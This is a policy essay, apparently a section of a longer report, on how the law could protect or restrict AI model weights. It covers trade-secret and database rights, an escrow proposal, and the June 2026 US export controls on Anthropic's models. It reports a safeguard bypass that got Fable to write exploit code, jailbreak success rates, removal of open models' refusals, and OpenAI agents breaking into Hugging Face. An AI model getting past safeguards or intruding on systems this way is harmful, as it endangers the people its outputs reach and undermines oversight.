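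In *Feist* (1991), the telephone directory case, the Supreme Court made clear that a claim like AP's does not establish copyright. Feist had copied listings from a directory published by Rural, a Kansas telephone company, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Court allowed the copying but did not overrule the 1918 decision, which it treated as resting on grounds outside copyright. An argument from incentives would not have helped Rural anyway, since state regulations already required it to publish a directory every year.

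A few states, most notably New York, still recognise the claim that AP won. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a federal appeals court limited it to time-sensitive information that costs money to gather. A direct competitor's free riding must also reduce the incentive to produce the information so much that its existence or quality would be substantially threatened. The NBA could not meet that test against a pager service that sent out live scores. An AI company suing a distiller could probably show that it had spent a great deal, that its lead was brief, and that the distiller was a direct competitor free riding on its work. It would have trouble showing that this threatened the model's existence, because so much money is still flowing into frontier training.

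China has gone further in protecting weights themselves. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, used drawings it had commissioned from artists to train a model that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters in real time. Yiruike's B612 app later offered a similar filter. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling against Yiruike. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the judges found the two models' architecture and the data in their layers nearly identical, and noted that Yiruike had offered no evidence of substantial differences.

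Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not copyright. The judges reasoned that Douyin's heavy investment in the model, and the income and competitive advantage it gained from the model, amounted to an interest the law protects. They found that Yiruike had breached the industry's accepted business ethics by using the structure and parameters without permission. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) described the ruling as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that in September the Supreme People's Court included an AI model weights case in its list of typical unfair competition cases, which it publishes to help courts decide consistently.

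This is close to the 1918 reasoning, since both claims rest on investment and are made against a competitor. It would help a company whose stolen weights a business had used in a rival product. It would probably not bind someone who downloads a leaked copy out of curiosity, since that person is not competing with anyone. It also does not clearly cover distillation, because a distilled model has its own parameters and the Beijing judges relied on how closely the two sets of parameters matched.

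### The European database right

A 1996 European Union directive created a right that protects investment itself, even against people who have no contract with the investor. Anyone in the EU who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them for 15 years, even if nothing about the database is original. Substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term. The EU wanted to stimulate investment and close the gap with the United States, which had no such right and never adopted one. Comparing the two economies therefore gives some evidence of the right's effects.

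The European Commission has twice examined the database right and found no clear effect. Its *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005) reports that the largest international directory of databases had 3,092 European entries in 1998, as countries were putting the directive into national law, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. It concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on production. Publishers disagreed strongly and told the Commission that the right was crucial to their business.

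The second review, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), treated the right as economically justified only if it leads people to produce more. Between 2002 and 2004, the European share of listed databases fell from 33 to 24 per cent, while the American share rose from 62 to 72 per cent. The ratio was fairly stable after that, and by 2013 the directory listed 4,684 databases in Europe and 14,604 in the United States. Most database owners in one survey said that the right had not influenced their decisions to invest, although about half of those in a separate consultation thought that it encouraged investment. Owners valued the right mainly for use against third parties with whom they had no contract, such as companies that scrape websites.

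These figures are rough, because a directory counts databases regardless of size or quality and many other things affect how many a country produces. The Commission advised caution. Still, the law's supporters had more than twenty years to find a measurable increase in investment, and the Commission twice asked for evidence and did not get it.

Whether the database right covers model weights is doubtful. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that investment in a database includes money spent on collecting existing data but not on creating new data, and developers spend their money creating weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* suggests avoiding this problem by treating training as an expensive way of organising information that was already in the training texts. The French law firm Dreyfus thinks the right generally does not apply, because a model is a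 set of learned relationships, not a collection of items that people can look up individually. That seems the more natural reading, since a single weight is of no use by itself. Only makers based in the EU can claim the right, so it would not protect the American companies that own most closed frontier models.

### What exclusion did to later research

The worked example leaves out the people who would have built something new on a model if they had been free to. The best evidence about them comes from the human genome. The public Human Genome Project was sequencing the genome and posting its data online for anyone to use. In 1999 a private company, Celera, began doing the same work faster. It published a draft in 2001 but controlled the data by contract. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, and companies had to negotiate a licence for any product. Celera's control of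 the data on each gene ended when the public project resequenced that gene, in 2002 or 2003.

Celera had no patent on most of these genes, and the data would soon be free. Drug companies still paid it between $5 million and $15 million a year. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said the companies signed up "knowing damn well the data was going to be in the public domain". They were paying for a lead of about two years, much as customers of a closed model pay for a lead of a few months.

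Williams (2010; final version 2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this history to measure how the contracts affected later research. Celera had controlled 1,682 of 27,882 genes. By 2009, about 3 per cent of Celera's genes were used in a commercial diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the other genes sequenced in the same year. Celera's genes had also led to fewer papers, averaging 1.2 each compared with 2.1 for the other group.

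That comparison could mislead, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first and may have left Celera with less important ones. Williams therefore ran two more tests. One followed each gene over time and found that research on it rose when Celera's control ended. The other compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier papers about a gene did not predict its group, so the timing was close to random. Publications on the two groups soon ran at similar rates, but knowledge about the second group stayed roughly a year behind. Across the tests, Celera's control reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

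Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes, in which case the total loss was smaller. Celera may also have done more good than harm, because its arrival pushed the public project to speed up, and Celera might never have entered without the prospect of selling its data. Williams suggests that a government could have kept that benefit and avoided the loss by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data, much like the $40 million prize.

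The result may not hold for every kind of exclusion. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and concluded that on average the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later work. One possible reason is that a patent publishes the invention, so researchers can read it without agreeing to anyone's terms, whereas Celera's users had to accept the company's terms to see its data.

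Closed weights are more like Celera's data than like a patented gene, though they are more restricted in one respect, because academics cannot see them at all. Customers can build a great deal on a model's answers, whereas Celera's contracts made it harder for companies to build on its data. But customers cannot take the model apart or adapt it beyond what the company allows. The AI Security Institute points out that some kinds of safety research require the weights, and the 4 million lost subscribers do not include the people who would do that research.

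## Exclusive rights granted by the state on conditions

A state can grant a company an exclusive right in exchange for something, without deciding that the company deserves it. The company can then use the state's courts to stop others from doing what the right covers. In 1449, for example, Henry VI of England gave a Flemish glassmaker, John of Utynam, a twenty-year monopoly on a method of making coloured glass and expected him to teach the method to the king's subjects.

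Such a grant burdens everyone who would otherwise have copied the method, so the public gains only if it gets something it would not have got anyway. Congress has not made such a bargain over model weights. To make one, it would have to decide how long the right lasts, what the holder must disclose, whether the holder must license others, what the holder pays, and when the state can take the right back.

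### Patents

An American patent lasts twenty years from the date of application. In return, the inventor must disclose the invention, and the patent office publishes most applications after eighteen months. Owners also pay renewal fees that rise over time, and many let a patent lapse once it stops making money.

Patent owners can usually refuse to license anyone, although the federal government may use any patented invention if it pays reasonable compensation. AT&T accepted a much wider duty in 1956, when it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications but had no effect within the industry, where AT&T could still shut out competitors in other ways. A duty to license model weights might likewise do little for companies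 that cannot get the chips to run them.

Weights are hard to disclose in words, but patent law already provides for inventions with this problem. Someone who patents a microorganism that cannot be adequately described can deposit a sample with a recognised culture collection, which must supply it to others once the patent issues.

Inventors may decline the patent bargain and keep their inventions secret. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court let the states continue protecting trade secrets in patentable inventions, partly because it expected few inventors to choose this weaker protection over a patent. But when Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing in 1994, they found that most industries relied mainly on secrecy and a head start, and least on patents.

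### Ten years for a chip layout

In the late 1970s, American chip makers complained, much as AI developers do now, that they spent millions of dollars on products that rivals could copy for a fraction of the cost. *The Need to Abolish Registration for Integrated Circuit Topographies Under TRIPS* (Kukkonen, 1997) explains why existing law did not help. Layouts were rarely novel enough to patent, and a patent took two or three years to get, by which time the chip was often off the market. The Copyright Office refused to register the layouts because they were useful objects. Secrecy could not protect the layouts either, because anyone could buy the chip and photograph its layers.

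Congress responded with the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which gives the owner of an original layout ten years of exclusive rights to reproduce it and to import or distribute chips that contain it (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 91*). Protection starts at registration or first sale, whichever comes first, and ends early if the owner does not apply to register within two years of the first sale. The registration fee was $20 in the 1990s. According to Kukkonen, owners had to submit a sample chip but did not have to disclose the layout.

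In return for granting the right, the public benefits mostly from the limits on it. Competitors may copy a layout to study it and use what they learn in an original layout of their own. Someone who buys pirated chips in good faith owes nothing for those they resell before learning of the protection, and only a reasonable royalty on those they resell afterwards. Anyone who buys a genuine chip may use or resell it. The right therefore affects control of compute only by limiting who can make the chips, and gives the designer no say over who runs which models on them.

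Lawyers expected a lot of litigation, but Kasch (1993) counted one published case in eight years, *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices*. In 2005 an appeals court upheld another verdict, for Altera against Clear Logic. Companies registered more than 12,000 layouts through 1996, or about 1,000 a year, but JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened* cites a study that found little over 1,000 in total from 2008 to 2012. Intel, which had sued the Copyright Office in 1977 to get a chip design registered and was the first company to register under the new law, registered nothing in 1996.

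The small number of lawsuits might mean that the law deterred copying, but deterrence cannot explain the small number of registrations, because an owner who does not register loses the protection after two years. Kukkonen suggests that Intel no longer needed the right, since it had few direct competitors, a strong name and manufacturing processes that others could not match. Chip makers asked for the law when copying was easy and lost interest as copying became hard.

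A developer that keeps its weights closed has less reason to register them, just as Intel eventually had less reason to register its chip layouts. Customers never hold the file, so they cannot copy it directly, as someone could copy a chip by photographing its layers. The right would be worth more to companies that release weights publicly, as Moonshot AI does, or supply them to customers who want to run a model on their own machines.

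The limits of the chip law would also suit weights fairly well. Under the good-faith rule, a student who downloaded a leaked model without knowing it was stolen would pay a royalty after notice instead of facing ruinous liability. The reverse engineering rule would help developers less, because a distiller could cite it. Someone who studies a model's answers and trains new weights of a different design is closer to the competitor Congress chose to allow than to the pirate it meant to stop.

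### Radio frequencies

Two radio stations on one frequency in the same city interfere with each other, so there has to be a rule about who transmits. From 1927, a federal commission assigned frequencies for free. When several applicants wanted the same one, officials held hearings to decide who would best serve the public interest.

Ronald Coase's 1959 article *The Federal Communications Commission* attacked this system. Its defenders said that the government had to choose who got frequencies because they were scarce. Coase replied that nearly everything people want is scarce, including land and labour, and that buyers usually compete for it by offering money. He argued that the government had to define what each holder could do, because nobody can trade a right with unclear limits, but could then sell the rights to the highest bidders and let them resell. The public would receive money that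 the government was giving away to broadcasters.

Congress took more than thirty years to accept auctions. In the early 1980s it let the commission replace slow hearings with lotteries, and speculators sent in hundreds of thousands of applications for mobile phone licences. The winners of a Cape Cod licence soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the first, in July 1994, raised $617 million from ten paging licences.

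Despite the name, spectrum licences are state grants, because they keep everyone else off the frequency. They run for a fixed term, and holders commonly have to serve a certain share of the population. The government can legally cancel them, but this is difficult in practice. NextWave bid about $4.7 billion for licences in 1996, failed to pay and went bankrupt. The US Federal Communications Commission cancelled the licences and auctioned them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had forbidden the cancellation.

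Coase's argument is about who should get something that only one party can use at a time, so it applies to chips but hardly at all to weights, which many parties can use at once. Auctioning weights would also make no sense, since only the developer has them. But any grant carries the risk shown by the Cape Cod sale, where the government gave away a valuable right and the first holder kept its value. A renewal fee that rises steeply could recover some of that value.

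### A right in weights with the file in escrow

Escrow means leaving something with a neutral party who hands it over when a stated event occurs. Software buyers use it to get the source code if the supplier goes out of business. It could also give a grant of exclusive rights over model weights a definite end.

Suppose a developer could register a model when first selling access to it. The developer would deposit the weights, and the code needed to run them, with an independent agent. The agent would have to run the deposited model and compare its answers with those of the public service, to check that the developer hadn't deposited a weaker model. For two years the developer could stop anyone, including people it had no dealings with, from copying or hosting the weights or slightly altered versions of them. Rivals could still train their own models, and academics could get a licence to study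 this one. After two years, the agent would publish the deposited weights and code.

| | US patent | US chip layout | US mobile spectrum | Draft right in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 20 years from filing | 10 years | Usually 10 to 15 years, renewable | 2 years from first sale |
| What the public gets | A published description | Freedom to reverse engineer | Auction money and coverage | The weights at expiry |
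| Duty to license | Rarely | No, but royalties only from good-faith buyers | Generally no | Yes, for research |
| Price | Rising renewal fees | A small fee | The winning bid | Rising renewal fee |
| Loss of the right | If the office finds it invalid | If the owner does not register in time | For breach, with difficulty | If the deposit is false |

Each model would get one term of exclusive rights. If the term restarted with new investment, as it does under the EU database right, a company could extend its control by retraining the same model.

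#### Commercial life

The term would have to be long enough for the developer to recover its costs and short enough for the weights to still be useful when released. Anyone can already download models about as good as the closed ones of four to eight months earlier, so weights released from escrow after 24 months would be 16 to 20 months behind what was already free. Only a term of under four months would be sure to avoid this, but in the previous section's worked example, even an unchallenged seller needed two and a half years to recover its costs. A company with a much larger market would need less time, but it would still have to recover all its costs in under four months.

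Old weights have other uses. A business may have built its work around one model, and researchers may want to know how it came to behave as it did. The important date for them is when the company stops selling access to the model, so a better rule might be to publish the weights then. This would also help customers who, like the translator, had come to depend on the model.

#### A dangerous model

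The release of model weights cannot be reversed, whereas a patent office can cancel a bad patent. Even companies that favour open weights accept this: NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. An automatic release date is therefore risky, because whoever holds the weights would have to publish them even if the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens.

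The delay removes much of the risk of publishing the weights, and much of their value, because open models may have caught up by then. If they have, publication adds little to what a criminal can do. The exceptions are abilities that open models still lack, and old weights that become more capable when someone trains them further with newer methods.

The agent could test each model before release and withhold the dangerous ones, but then the companies with the most dangerous models would keep exclusive control the longest, so a company might prefer to fail the test. To remove that incentive, the law could require the owner of a withheld model to provide something in place of release, such as access for outside researchers on secure machines or a payment large enough to discourage failing.

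The escrow agent would also hold copies of many companies' best models, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. Courts might find, as a Munich court did, that weights contain copies of protected texts, in which case the agent would infringe copyright by publishing them.

#### The option of secrecy

A closed developer already has control with no time limit, so it would gain little from registering. It would get a claim against strangers after a theft, but would have to give up the file in two years. A company would accept that only if it greatly feared theft or wanted to distribute its weights. The history of the chip law suggests that few companies would register.

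Congress could make secrecy less attractive by withdrawing trade secret protection from models that a company sells but does not register. Companies could still protect their weights with security measures, and might spend more on them. Congress could also make the deposit a condition of something companies need, such as government contracts or, if the law came to require it, permission to release a model. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), a blog post addressed to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, instead proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, on the day they release it. Gold wants to slow development, and the rule might well do that. It would exempt internal models, so a company could avoid it by keeping its best model for its own use.

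### The safe-harbour proposal

In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a bargain in the Manhattan Institute memo *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. AI labs would get the antitrust safe harbour they had requested, which would protect them from liability for cooperating with competitors. In return, any lab using it would commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

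The labs want protection because agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law, including some made for safety. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill that would protect legitimate security cooperation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow development could look like one to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours give only partial protection. Amodei called for such a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined his call the same day.

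An antitrust waiver would exempt the labs from a rule rather than grant them an exclusive right. The exemption would help them guard the control they already have, for example by letting them jointly track customers who distil their models. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies ask whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. A duty to release weights addresses that objection directly, since it creates competition below the frontier.

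Gupta, Fuller and Speer want the releases mainly as an alternative to Chinese models, which made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. They blame this partly on American open releases being one-off events that developers cannot plan around. They also report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, its staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model on their own servers.

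The memo predicts that competing hosts will push the price of released models towards the cost of computing. That may take a while, since it did not happen on K3's first day. Each release would also have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. The memo acknowledges that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow.

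It is also unclear how much the labs would give up in return for the safe harbour. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already sharing information about distillation by April 2026 without one. Protection for an agreement to slow down would be worth more to them, but it would carry more risk for the public because such an agreement can also keep prices up.

### Objections from the labs

According to the Manhattan Institute, the labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. Anyone who holds a model's weights can query it without limit, and no company can close their account. They would be distilling the released version, not the flagship, so the danger depends on how much of the flagship's ability the released version has. The memo calls for the released version to be capable, which increases the danger.

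In July, before the memo appeared, Anthropic said that it opposes banning open-weight models and considers those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It worries that guardrails are very hard to apply to open weights and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and the memo's evaluation condition partly meets this demand. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it regards open source as part of wider access, within a national framework that it has not described in detail.

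The labs also have a commercial interest in these warnings. Axios reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to hold back competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the labs' safety concerns are genuine but that their market position is vulnerable. The labs' commercial interest is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests, but it doesn't justify dismissing the point about withdrawal. NVIDIA makes the same point in its letter, although it sells more chips if more people run models.

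### Objections from people who think release unsafe

In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that frontier open-weight models are unsafe and cannot be made safe. He says lawmakers cannot both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophes. The memo's bargain avoids this conflict only if the evaluators can block a release, but then the release schedule is no longer predictable. A lab that had promised a model for June would also press the evaluators to approve it.

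The evaluators would have to test the model as a criminal would use it. Tech Policy Press notes that people can sometimes remove an open model's safety controls in minutes. A model that is safe only because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests should therefore fail.

This weakens part of the memo's case for American weights. The memo cites a 2025 government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But someone who downloads an American model can remove its refusals. The memo's evidence on hijacking, in which an outsider tricks somebody's AI agent into working against them, is more relevant. OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same test, and the person running an agent has good reason to keep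 that defence. American releases could therefore make honest users safer without doing much to stop dishonest ones.

*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating frontier labs, proposes a more limited release. After a set delay, labs would have to publish "analog" models capped at a small fraction of the frontier model's size. Researchers could apply much of what they learned from these to the larger model, while competitors and criminals would gain little. But models that small would probably not achieve the memo's main purpose of winning developers back from Qwen and DeepSeek.

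Evaluators could also compare each release with the best open model available and pass it if it added no dangerous ability. That would allow an American equivalent of K3 but not a model much better at finding software flaws. It would also let Chinese developers set the limit on what American labs could publish. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) instead proposes that the government make safer open-weight models a national priority. If the government paid for these models itself, as with the $40 million prize, it would not need to offer the labs an exemption.

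Under the memo's bargain, Congress could withdraw the safe harbour from a lab that stopped releasing models, but it would have no such remedy if the evaluators passed a model they should have stopped.

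## State licences to release a model

Under the Manhattan Institute's bargain, an evaluator could stop a lab from publishing a model. This is a licensing power, unlike a patent office's power to grant claims against copiers. A state licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as driving a lorry, practising medicine or selling a pesticide. Officials require licences for dangerous activities and grant them to applicants who show they can manage the danger, regardless of whether they were first, worked hard or spent a lot of money.

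A licence also gives its holder no claim against rivals. When Chicago let ride-hailing companies such as Uber operate under lighter rules than taxis, taxi owners sued, arguing that the city had taken the value of their licences. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2016. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a licence to run a coffee shop does not let its holder stop a tea shop from opening.

Licensing can still leave few rivals. A government can cap the number of licences, as Chicago did with taxis, or set conditions that only large companies can afford to meet. The companies that get licences then enjoy much of the benefit of an exclusive right, without anyone having decided that they deserve it.

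### The June 2026 controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

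Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic on Friday 12 June that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* describes the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because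 it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, while Fable stayed unavailable. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

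Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in return the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". DW reported that Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

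It is unclear how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and says that all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can repeat the test, whereas the government has published no evidence. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

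### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly concerned chip exports, but it would also have required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved.

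Companies had until May 2025 to comply. That month the department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* contrasts that announcement with the letter the department sent Anthropic thirteen months later. The rule would have applied to every developer above a published threshold, but it covered only the weights file. Lutnick's letter applied to one company and covered any use of the running model. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

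### Weights, answers or access

The Commerce Department's power here covered only exports, so the letter was lawful only if Anthropic exported something when a foreigner used Fable. The export might be the weights, the model's answers, or access to the model.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department had a plausible case. Export law covers "technology", which includes information, and treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Weights fit this category best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would therefore reach only Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company might need some of them to fix the problem.

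Answers might also count as technology, which the law defines as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every foreigner from every use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were not good enough. Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that access by itself is an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally reached foreigners who use American software online. The department had also taken the position that such use was not covered in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which companies still rely on, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

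Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay that could quote the letter, is much more sceptical. Lutnick had named the models, not their answers, and had not identified any controlled item that the answers would help someone make, so the essay concentrates on access. Under the regulations, a foreigner in the United States receives an export only if someone "releases" technology to them, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable users see its answers but never its weights, architecture or code.

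The department could reply that a user can get much of the model's ability out of it by distillation. The essay answers that engineers can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code of ordinary software from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from the rule on releases to foreigners. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model one. Distillation may well be the more serious danger, but that is a reason for Congress to change the law.

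The two readings agree more than their tone suggests. Both treat weights as technology and cast doubt on whether using a model online is an export. The essay is more convincing about the letter Lutnick sent, but Rozenshtein's argument about a model's answers could support a narrower order.

The provisions Lutnick cited also fitted poorly. One concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter also covered Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that statute's interagency and public notice process, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee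 that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

No court has decided these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Legion relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The case would have been hard to win anyway, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the statute normally used to challenge federal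 agencies.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed since

After June, the government went back to letting companies decide who gets access. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. Companies still face pressure to volunteer. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next lab did not come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

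Some of the bills in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring permission for every release. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July, is the most detailed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly that it could materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A suspension would last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and a court could review it. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. That would rule out another letter like Lutnick's if the stated reason were catastrophic risk, though perhaps not if it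 were ordinary espionage.

Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senators from both parties have discussed a similar power to block releases, which companies could challenge in court, but they had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

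Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, which sets a threshold much like the FRONTIER Act's but gives the government less power to halt models. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because two of its models were just shut down by letter. But it is also proposing limits on its own regulator, and a judge may be slow when a danger is only days away.

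The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process for models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

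Nobody could get a licence for superintelligence under the bill, so how it defines the term matters a lot. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face in July. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models that already exist. The pause might also favour today's leading developers, because it would stop newcomers from developing rival models and might leave existing ones on sale.

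Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal comes closest to a full licensing system. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and smaller companies would need charters from a new authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, include union and public-interest representatives on their boards, and get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework, which is not yet a bill, does not define "AI company".

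| | What needs permission first | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's June letter | Any foreign national's use of Fable or Mythos | The commerce secretary | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | The commerce secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | In committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
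| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development, once the pause ends; superintelligence stays illegal | A new federal agency | Introduced |
| Jayapal's charters | Operating at all, and each high-risk release | Congress, a new authority and safety inspectors | Framework only |

Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and could veto a bill.

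### Why a state might require permission

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government have the power to block or reverse releases that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which an agency must certify before they carry passengers. A qualified outsider would first test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

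The economic case for licensing is that a company earns money from every customer, but if one of them uses the model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. Courts can order compensation afterwards, but no company could pay for an epidemic. This argument does not give a company a right to own its model, so the FRONTIER Act would cover a developer's internal use as well as release.

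The case for requiring permission in advance is much stronger for weights than for access. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours, so officials can still stop a model if they were too lenient about access, although they cannot undo an attack or recover the answers that distillers have already collected. Nobody can recall published weights, so a decision about them is only useful before release. However, an American licence would not bind developers in other countries, and once K3 was online, the US government could only restrict the American companies that host it.

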